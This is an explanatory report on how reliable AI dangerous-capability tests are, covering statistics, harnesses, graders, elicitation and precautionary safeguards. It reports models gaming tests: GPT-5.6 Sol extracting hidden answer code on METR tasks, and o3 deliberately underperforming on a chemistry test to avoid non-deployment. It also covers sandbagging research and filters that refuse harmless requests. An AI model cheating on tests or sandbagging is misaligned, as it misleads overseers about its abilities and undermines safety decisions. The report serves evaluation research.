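If a model has the probability *p* of solving any one task, and a test has *n* independent tasks, the standard error of its success rate is:

*standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)*

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. In the water-utility case, the model solved 12 of 40 exercises, so *p* is about 0.3 and the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The true rate is probably within two standard errors of the score, or between about 16 and 44 per cent. The company would need four times as many exercises to halve the standard error.

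The formula gives too small a standard error when tasks are related. Suppose the 40 exercises come in eight groups of five, and each group uses one kind of flaw. If a model solves either all five exercises in a group or none of them, the company has only eight independent pieces of evidence, and the standard error is 16 points. Usually the results within a group are less strongly correlated. Statisticians then multiply the formula's standard error by √(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *m* is the size of a group and *r* is the correlation between results within it. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 12.5 points.

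Results from repeated attempts at the same task are also correlated. Seah and colleagues gave each model ten attempts at each of the 79 Intercode exercises. Model F succeeded about 56 per cent of the time. The standard error would be 1.8 percentage points if all 790 attempts were independent, and 5.6 if each exercise counted only once. For a claim about new exercises of the same kind, the right figure lies between the two. Model F had mixed results on 45 exercises, but it got the same result all ten times on the other 34, so the extra attempts added little there. The researchers found that uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

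Many researchers do not report such errors. Ulurmak and Kurban note that only 16 per cent of the 445 benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

#### Three successes in ten, or six

Long tests are expensive, so testers often make only a few attempts. On the British institute's simulated company network, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The standard-error formula is inaccurate for so few attempts, so statisticians calculate an exact interval from the probability of each possible number of successes. The 95 per cent intervals for the success rate are about 7 to 65 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 26 to 88 per cent for Mythos Preview.

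These intervals overlap widely, but the models may still differ. If two equally good models had nine successes in 20 attempts between them, they would end up at least this far apart by luck about 37 per cent of the time, so the result is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is the better attacker. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, testers would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and they would still have learned about only one network.

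#### Landing on the wrong side of a cut score

Suppose the cut score is 50 per cent and a model's true success rate is 45 per cent. In a test of 50 independent attempts, the model will reach 25 successes by luck about 28 per cent of the time. In a test of 500 attempts, it will reach 250 only about 1.4 per cent of the time. A model with a true rate of 55 per cent will fall below the cut score in about 20 per cent of the short tests and 1 per cent of the long ones.

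| True success rate | Wrong result in 50 attempts | Wrong result in 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 45 per cent (should fall below the cut score) | 28% | 1.4% |
| 55 per cent (should reach it) | 20% | 1.1% |

The developer adds unnecessary safeguards if the 45 per cent model reaches the cut score, and releases a model without the safeguards it needs if the 55 per cent model falls short. A developer who worries more about the second mistake can act at a lower score. In the water-utility case, a model that would solve exactly half of all such exercises scores below 15 out of 40 in only about 4 per cent of tests, so the company would rarely miss such a model if it acted at 15 instead of 20.

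Developers also need to decide in advance how many times they will run a test. Otherwise, a company could rerun the 50-attempt test until it got a score it liked. In five runs, the model with a true rate of 55 per cent would have about a two-thirds chance of falling below the cut score at least once.

### When the procedure changes the answer

More attempts do not make a result more reliable when it depends on a choice the testers made. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on its software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of agent software. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids as cheating. In one task, the model extracted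 hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range in which the tasks measure reliably |

Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been informative. This is why the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the model's developer.

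How to count cheating depends on what the testers want to know. A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the programming, so the attempt should count as a failure in a test of programming, but a successful exploit is evidence of hacking skill. METR suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats. If so, two laboratories could get different results even if they scored cheating the same way.

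#### The software around the model

Testers connect a model to a test through a harness, the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions. ARC Prize, a foundation, runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. It scores models on how efficiently they solve the games compared with people. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

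With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, used features that OpenAI had designed for its models. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the record when it became too long. The harness affected the score more than the reasoning setting did. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter, well above its best result with the standard harness. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

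OpenAI had already investigated the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out each game again. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

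Readers can easily miss such a difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only the second figure came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, which is still a large improvement.

#### Correct answers marked wrong

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. In each, a model changes a piece of software and automatic tests check whether the change works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, in which at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. At least 59.4 per cent of the audited problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that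 a correct solution did not need. For example, one problem's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

The auditors chose the 138 problems because OpenAI's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole set. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 per cent of the 500. If all 82 were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent. The best models scored 80.9 per cent at the time of the audit, so much of the gap between their score and 100 per cent may have come from the tests.

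Repeated runs would not reveal this kind of error, because a flawed test rejects the same correct solution every time. Scores can also be too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its written reasoning included details of a later release of the software. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too.

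ARC-AGI-3 and SWE-bench Verified test general capability, so neither result measures a danger directly. But dangerous-capability tests also need a harness and a way of marking answers. A hacking test that accepted only one method of attack could fail a model that broke in another way, and the low score could falsely reassure the developer.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Several laboratories have to test the same model to find out how much a result depends on who runs the test. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science have tried this in three published exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) lists a pilot by the American, British and Singaporean institutes in November 2024, an exercise on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on AI agents in July 2025. The United States did not take part in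 the third. The paper found no later published exercise.

The second exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third had nine participants and two parts, one on hacking and one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Its organisers cared more about learning what makes such tests go wrong than about the models' scores.

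#### The hacking tests

The British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia all started by giving each model the same tools, ten attempts per exercise and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Each then changed different settings and kept the rest fixed.

Most changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, though removing a tool was a mild test because the tool's program stayed on the computer and the models found simple ways to run it. Doubling the token limit also produced almost no extra successes. Model E used up the original limit in about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench attempts, but it was mostly repeating itself without making progress.

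On the Intercode exercises, raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average score by about 39 per cent but hardly changed Model F's. (The exercise's closing summary swaps the two models, which contradicts its detailed results.) Two institutes that both used a high temperature would therefore have agreed with each other while underestimating Model E.

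The researchers also found faults in the test environment. In one Intercode exercise, the models needed a file from the internet that they could not reach, and both failed all ten attempts. In another, the instructions referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. An automatic search found signs of such faults in 40 per cent of Model F's failures and 13 per cent of Model E's. The models could still have solved some of these exercises in other ways, but their scores may have been too low.

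Seah and colleagues recommend trying out settings on a few representative tasks before the full test, to find settings that suit each model. They would set the token limit high enough that more tokens no longer help, and they warn that stronger models may need more than these two did. They also want testers to check that every task is possible and to consider leaving out tasks that models repeatedly failed because of faults in the environment. Reports should always give the number of attempts and the confidence intervals.

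#### Disagreement between graders

The fraud and leakage tests needed graders, because a program cannot easily decide whether an agent behaved safely. Two AI models and people from the institutes marked every result. Depending on the language, the better AI grader disagreed with the human verdict on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. The overall pass rate was roughly 35 per cent. Two graders who each passed that share of tasks at random would disagree on 45.5 per cent, so in its worst language the weaker AI grader was not much better than guessing.

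The AI graders were usually more lenient than people. In one case, an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Human graders failed it for having started, while some AI graders passed it because it had not finished. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

Clearer marking rules can reduce such disagreement. In a later joint test, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) replaced general judgements with 5 to 15 yes-or-no questions for each task. For example, they asked whether an email contained a particular kind of password rather than whether it contained sensitive information. They also counted how often an agent failed before it reached the point where it could leak data, since an agent that fails to send an email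 cannot leak anything in it.

#### Differences between laboratories

The 2025 exercise could not show how much the laboratories affected the results. In the fraud and leakage part, Singapore ran all the main tests, and each institute translated and graded the tasks in its own languages. A difference between, say, French and Korean results could come from the model, the translation or the graders. Each model also attempted the 156 tasks only once in each language. For a pass rate of 46 per cent, the standard error is about 4 percentage points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

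Baek and colleagues came closer to measuring how the laboratory running a test affects the result. The institutes of Singapore and South Korea agreed on 12 everyday office and customer-service tasks and on the main features of the agent software, but each built its own version of the test to see whether the differences affected the findings. Both used an AI model to play the person giving the agent its task. In the Korean version, the agent had to choose to ask this simulated user a question, while in the Singaporean version the software passed messages between the two.

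None of the three agents did every task both correctly and safely. The two institutes deliberately kept their versions of the test different so that they could observe the same problem under different conditions. This is a good way to check whether a general finding holds up. But if an agent did better in one version, the institutes would have trouble telling which of the many differences had caused it. To find out, they could swap one part at a time, such as the simulated user.

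The Network has since begun to write down common practice. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that the Network's members agree that other testers should in principle be able to repeat a test, and that results need uncertainty estimates. In July 2026 the Network completed its first guidance document, which, according to the AI Security Institute, covers how to keep settings and scoring comparable, which records to keep and how to find faults. The next round is due to give more attention to tests of AI agents, where the joint exercises had most of their problems.

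### Standard or tailored procedures

A standard procedure gives every model the same tools, instructions and budget, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the models. Other laboratories can also repeat the procedure, and researchers can use it to follow progress over the years. ARC Prize also keeps its harness plain because it believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games without special help.

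OpenAI objects that a generic harness can hide what a model can do, and prefers the settings its customers use. The joint exercise's recommendation to choose settings for each model also supports tailoring. Standard tests ran Model E at a high temperature and GPT-5.6 Sol without its earlier reasoning, conditions that did not suit them.

But results are harder to compare when the software is tailored to the model. If one team spends a day adjusting its software and another spends a month, their scores partly reflect that difference in effort. Powerful tools may also account for part of a score. When Astra could write and run its own code in a third harness, ARC Prize treated the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had no such help.

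This last difficulty matters less for a decision about dangerous capabilities. An attacker will also combine the model with the best tools available and adjust them to the target, so the developer needs to know how well the model and tools perform together. A standard test can still show whether a new model is more capable than the last one, but a low score on it is weak grounds for releasing the model.

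Developers have less reason to look for a faulty harness when a low score is welcome. OpenAI investigated the ARC-AGI-3 result because its model looked worse than the company believed it was. On a test of whether a model can help with biological weapons, a similar fault would make the model look safer, and the release could go ahead on schedule. An outside tester is more likely to find the fault if the developer publishes the settings and lets others change them.

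Testers can report results from more than one procedure. ARC Prize now reports results from both of its main harnesses and labels each. A government institute could do the same with a hacking test, and state how many days its staff spent on the tailored version. Testers should choose the settings on practice tasks and then measure the model on fresh ones, because otherwise they may pick settings that scored well by chance.

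The developer also has to use each cut score with the procedure the experts set it for. If ARC-AGI-3 were a dangerous-capability test with a cut score of 80 per cent, Astra would have scored below that with one harness and above it with the other.

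## What it shows when a model fails a dangerous-capability test

When a model fails to break into a test network, the testers learn only that these attempts, with these tools, did not work. A success shows that the model can break in under those conditions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a success as a lower bound on a model's ability. They argue that current methods cannot establish an upper bound, because someone may later find a better way to use the same model.

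In 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT parts of the simulation. A later version of Mythos solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder. Because the two versions differ, this does not prove that the earlier one could have solved it, but defenders who treated the first failure as a lasting limit would soon have been wrong.

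### From a failed test to a safe release

A developer who releases a model because it failed a test relies on four premises:

1. The testers made enough attempts to notice a rare success.
2. They brought out the model's full ability with suitable prompts, tools and training.
3. The model did not deliberately underperform.
4. Nobody will make the model much more capable after the test, whether with new tools or further training.

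So the model will not show the dangerous capability in use.

The second premise is harder to meet for some threats than for others. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart think testers need only be better than attackers at getting results out of the model. Testers can have an advantage because the developer can give them a version without safety training or let them train the model for the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if the developer publishes the model's files or someone steals them. For an AI system that acts on its own, testers would have to find everything the system could do.

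### How many failed attempts are enough

Suppose a model has the probability *p* of succeeding in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with *n* failures, statisticians look for the value of *p* at which such a streak would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05*

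Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 100 attempts with no success, the 95 per cent upper bound on the success rate is about 3 per cent.

| Runs, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 later runs, at that rate |
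|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |

(For 10 runs the approximation would give 30 per cent, so the table uses the exact figure.) The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be zero. But if it is 3 per cent, an attacker who runs the model 1,000 times can expect about 30 successes. GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on the Zero Energy range had a median cost of $168 a run, and at that price each success would cost about $5,600. A low success rate gives more protection when each attempt takes months of laboratory work or alerts the victim.

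Medical researchers also use the rule of three when nobody in a drug trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule accounts only for the number of patients, so it cannot correct for a careless search or, in AI testing, for poor elicitation.

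The rule also assumes that later attempts will resemble the tested ones. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that success rates over many attempts differ depending on whether the attempts are near-copies of one prompt, independent variations or attacks that adapt to earlier failures. Outsiders can also try far more ideas than a test team. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems.

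#### Forecasting successes that the test did not find

A few unusual prompts may account for most of the danger. If one prompt in 100,000 gets harmful help half the time and the rest never do, a test of 1,000 random prompts has a 99 per cent chance of missing it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such cases from small tests. For each prompt, they measured how likely the model was to produce the harmful output, even if it had not yet done so, and called this the prompt's elicitation probability.

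They then took the ten prompts with the highest probabilities and worked out how quickly the probability rose as prompts became rarer, for example from the top 1 per cent to the top 0.1 per cent. By extending that trend, they could estimate the most effective prompt in a much larger set. For a deployment in which each prompt produces one output, the chance of at least one harmful output is:

*1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)*

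where each *p* is the elicitation probability of one prompt.

When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for the most dangerous prompt, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close, and 34 per cent were too low. A simpler method that assumed a standard bell curve gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time.

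The forecast gives a developer more information than a count of zero does, but it applies only to prompts of the same kind as those in the test. Jones and colleagues did not include attackers who learn from each failure, and ten prompts are a small basis for a forecast.

### How much better elicitation can add

Barnett and Thiergart give an example from 2024, in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the software flaws of one kind in a cyber test. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them after several. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR found elicitation affected results on some agent tasks much more than the model version did.

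Recent models can still score much higher when given more tokens or different settings. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), varied how many tokens a model could use in a simulated company network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps with 10 million tokens and about 16 with 100 million. This 59 per cent gain required more money but no extra skill. AISI found that Mythos Preview was also still improving at 100 million tokens and expected it to improve further with more. On the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

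More resources do not always raise a model's score. In the government institutes' joint exercise, doubling the token limit hardly helped. A developer therefore cannot apply a fixed correction for elicitation, such as doubling every score, and has to check whether each model is still improving when the test ends.

Fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) can also reveal skills that prompting misses. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) trained models to hide some of their skills and then tried to recover them. Better prompts were enough on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on a programming task. The researchers knew how much there was to find because they had trained the models to hide it. Testers of a new model do not know that, so a score that has stopped rising may mean only that they have run out of ideas.

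### When a model may be holding back

A model may recognise a test (evaluation awareness) without deliberately underperforming on it (sandbagging), but it would need to recognise the test in order to sandbag.

Evaluation awareness has become more common. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that its rate had risen from 2 to 20.6 per cent during an experimental OpenAI training run. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, measured it from the model's written reasoning, so it would have missed any awareness the model did not write down.

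There is also some evidence of sandbagging. In an artificial scenario from the same research, OpenAI's o3 deliberately gave wrong answers on a chemistry test after reading that it would not be deployed if it did too well. This shows that a model can sandbag when given a reason to, but not how often models do so in ordinary tests, where nobody gives them one.

Sandbagging is difficult to measure because, as *Propensities Please* (2026) explains, testers may not know the model's true ability. To avoid this problem, the researchers first ask the model harmless questions with no mention of danger. They then repeat the questions it got right as part of a fictional dangerous-capability test. A sharp fall in the score would suggest sandbagging, but a small one would not, because a model that got a question right partly by luck may miss it the second time.

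Detecting deliberate underperformance is still unreliable. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained some models to underperform on certain tests, and a second team could not reliably tell which ones. Some researchers look instead for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that these methods work better on some models than on others and generalise poorly across types of deception.

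Training worked better than detection in the auditing game. When the second team trained the sandbagging models on correct examples of the task, the models regained their full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. This hardly matters for a release decision, because the developer needs to know what the model can do, whatever the reason for its earlier score.

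Barnett and Thiergart object that this remedy needs correct examples. Testers can train a model on known software flaws, but not on a kind of attack that no human has discovered. Also, researchers taught the models in the auditing game to underperform, and a model that developed the habit during ordinary training might respond differently.

### A mathematical model of late detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, ask how far past a danger line AI systems could get before tests revealed that they had crossed it. They place every capability on one scale of danger, and each test targets a point on that scale. In their model, a system always fails tests above its true level, so there are no false alarms, but it may also fail tests that it could have passed. The testers estimate a system's level as the highest one at which it passed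 a test.

The quality of the tests appears as a detection rate, *r*, which can differ between parts of the scale. If *r* is constant and the system is a distance *d* past the danger line, then:

*probability that the tests have revealed the crossing = 1 − e^(−r × d)*

A system one unit past the line has a 39 per cent chance of having been noticed if the rate *r* is 0.5, and an 86 per cent chance if *r* is 2. When testing is equally good along the whole scale, the estimate settles about 1/*r* units below the true level, which is 2 units for the weak tests (*r* = 0.5) and half a unit for the strong ones (*r* = 2).

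Bova and colleagues compared these two rates on a scale from 0 to 10, with danger rising by one unit each period. The table shows the average delay in cases where the tests eventually reveal the crossing.

| Tests and danger line | Strong tests: never noticed | Strong tests: delay | Weak tests: never noticed | Weak tests: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even testing, line at 5 | Almost 0% | 0.5 periods | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
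| Few tests above 6, line at 5 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 | 40% | 1.27 |
| Few tests above 6, line higher up | Over 80% | About 1 | Over 80% | About 1 |

The average delay for weak tests falls from 1.5 to 1.27 periods in the second row only because many discoveries that would have come late never happen. A developer who looked only at the average delay would think that testing had improved.

Bova and colleagues also use their results to recommend splitting each period's testing budget between tests near the present frontier and tests for more severe dangers. If testers spend everything near the estimated level of current systems, their estimate falls further and further behind, because they base each new set of tests on an estimate that is already too low. If they concentrate on a distant danger line, they may not see systems approaching it and may have no safeguards ready. The paper gives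 no ideal ratio, which would depend on how fast danger rises and how much each test costs.

They also recommend starting to build tests early. Those who start late have less time to build the same tests and know less about how quickly danger is rising, so they are more likely to aim the tests at the wrong level. Competition makes this harder, because a company that expects a rival's release has a reason to keep testing short.

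Bova and colleagues' numbers are illustrative, not fitted to real tests. Real capabilities do not lie on one scale, and real tests produce false alarms. The formula also assumes that when one test misses a dangerous model, the others are no more likely to do so. But a faulty harness or a sandbagging model could make every test miss it. If there is a 10 per cent chance of such a problem, the chance of missing a dangerous model is at least 10 per cent, however many tests the developer adds.

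### Margins, fine-tuning and repeated tests

A developer can allow for some of these errors with a safety margin, but the right margin depends partly on how fast models improve. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially outperformed both trends.

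Suppose a developer tests its newest model every six months and considers the ability to complete 20-hour attacks dangerous. If the length of attack that models can complete doubles every 8 months, the developer would have to act when a model could complete 12-hour attacks, to avoid reaching 20 hours before the next test. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the developer would have to act at about 8 hours. A margin based on the November estimate would have been too small three months later.

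Fine-tuning a model before the test addresses the worry about hidden ability more directly. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fine-tuned model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High capability level in both fields. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary low score because the researchers had imitated what an attacker could do with the weights. A later attacker may still have better training methods, and OpenAI cannot take the weights back.

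Repeated testing after release works better for a model that stays on the developer's own computers. If new software makes the model better at hacking, the developer can test the two together and then add filters or restrict access. But attackers may discover the improvement before the developer does, so developers should retest when new tools appear or when they give the model more memory or computing time, as well as on fixed dates.

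### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

A developer can also stop treating a failed test as permission to release a model without safeguards. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which its policy required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had not established that the model had reached that threshold, but could no longer clearly rule it out as it had for earlier models. The protections included filters for dangerous biology requests and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model.

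OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent in July 2025, treating it as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe biological harm. In February 2026 it did the same in cybersecurity for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model.

These precautions may have been unnecessary. Claude Opus 4 was among the models in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, which found no clear benefit for beginners but was too small to show whether Anthropic's caution was needed.

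Filters meant to catch dangerous requests also catch harmless ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that an early version of its filters refused an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary traffic and raised computing costs by 23.7 per cent. Biologists probably sent a disproportionate share of the extra requests refused. In January 2026, Anthropic reported an improved version that refused 0.05 per cent and cost far less to run. When requests to GPT-5.3-Codex looked like risky hacking, OpenAI sent them to an older model, so security researchers whose work its filters misclassified got weaker help.

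Whether the precaution is worth its cost depends on the chance that the model is dangerous. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million a year and would prevent $1 billion of expected harm if the model had the capability. They are worth having if the chance that it has the capability is above 5 per cent. A developer whose tests can't bring its estimate of that chance below 5 per cent should add the safeguards, even if it thinks the model is probably harmless. When models improve quickly, a false alarm may also lead to only a few months of unnecessary protection, because the next model may need the same safeguards anyway.

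Taken literally, though, the policy would apply to every model, since no number of failed tests proves that a capability is absent. Developers need to state in advance how much doubt triggers the safeguards. Otherwise a cautious company may restrict harmless models, and a less cautious one may declare the danger ruled out after a few weak tests.

A developer that adds protections as a precaution also faces the same problem at the next threshold. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the Level 3 protections, it still had to decide whether the model needed the Level 4 protections. It concluded that the model did not, partly because of what the model had failed to do in tests.
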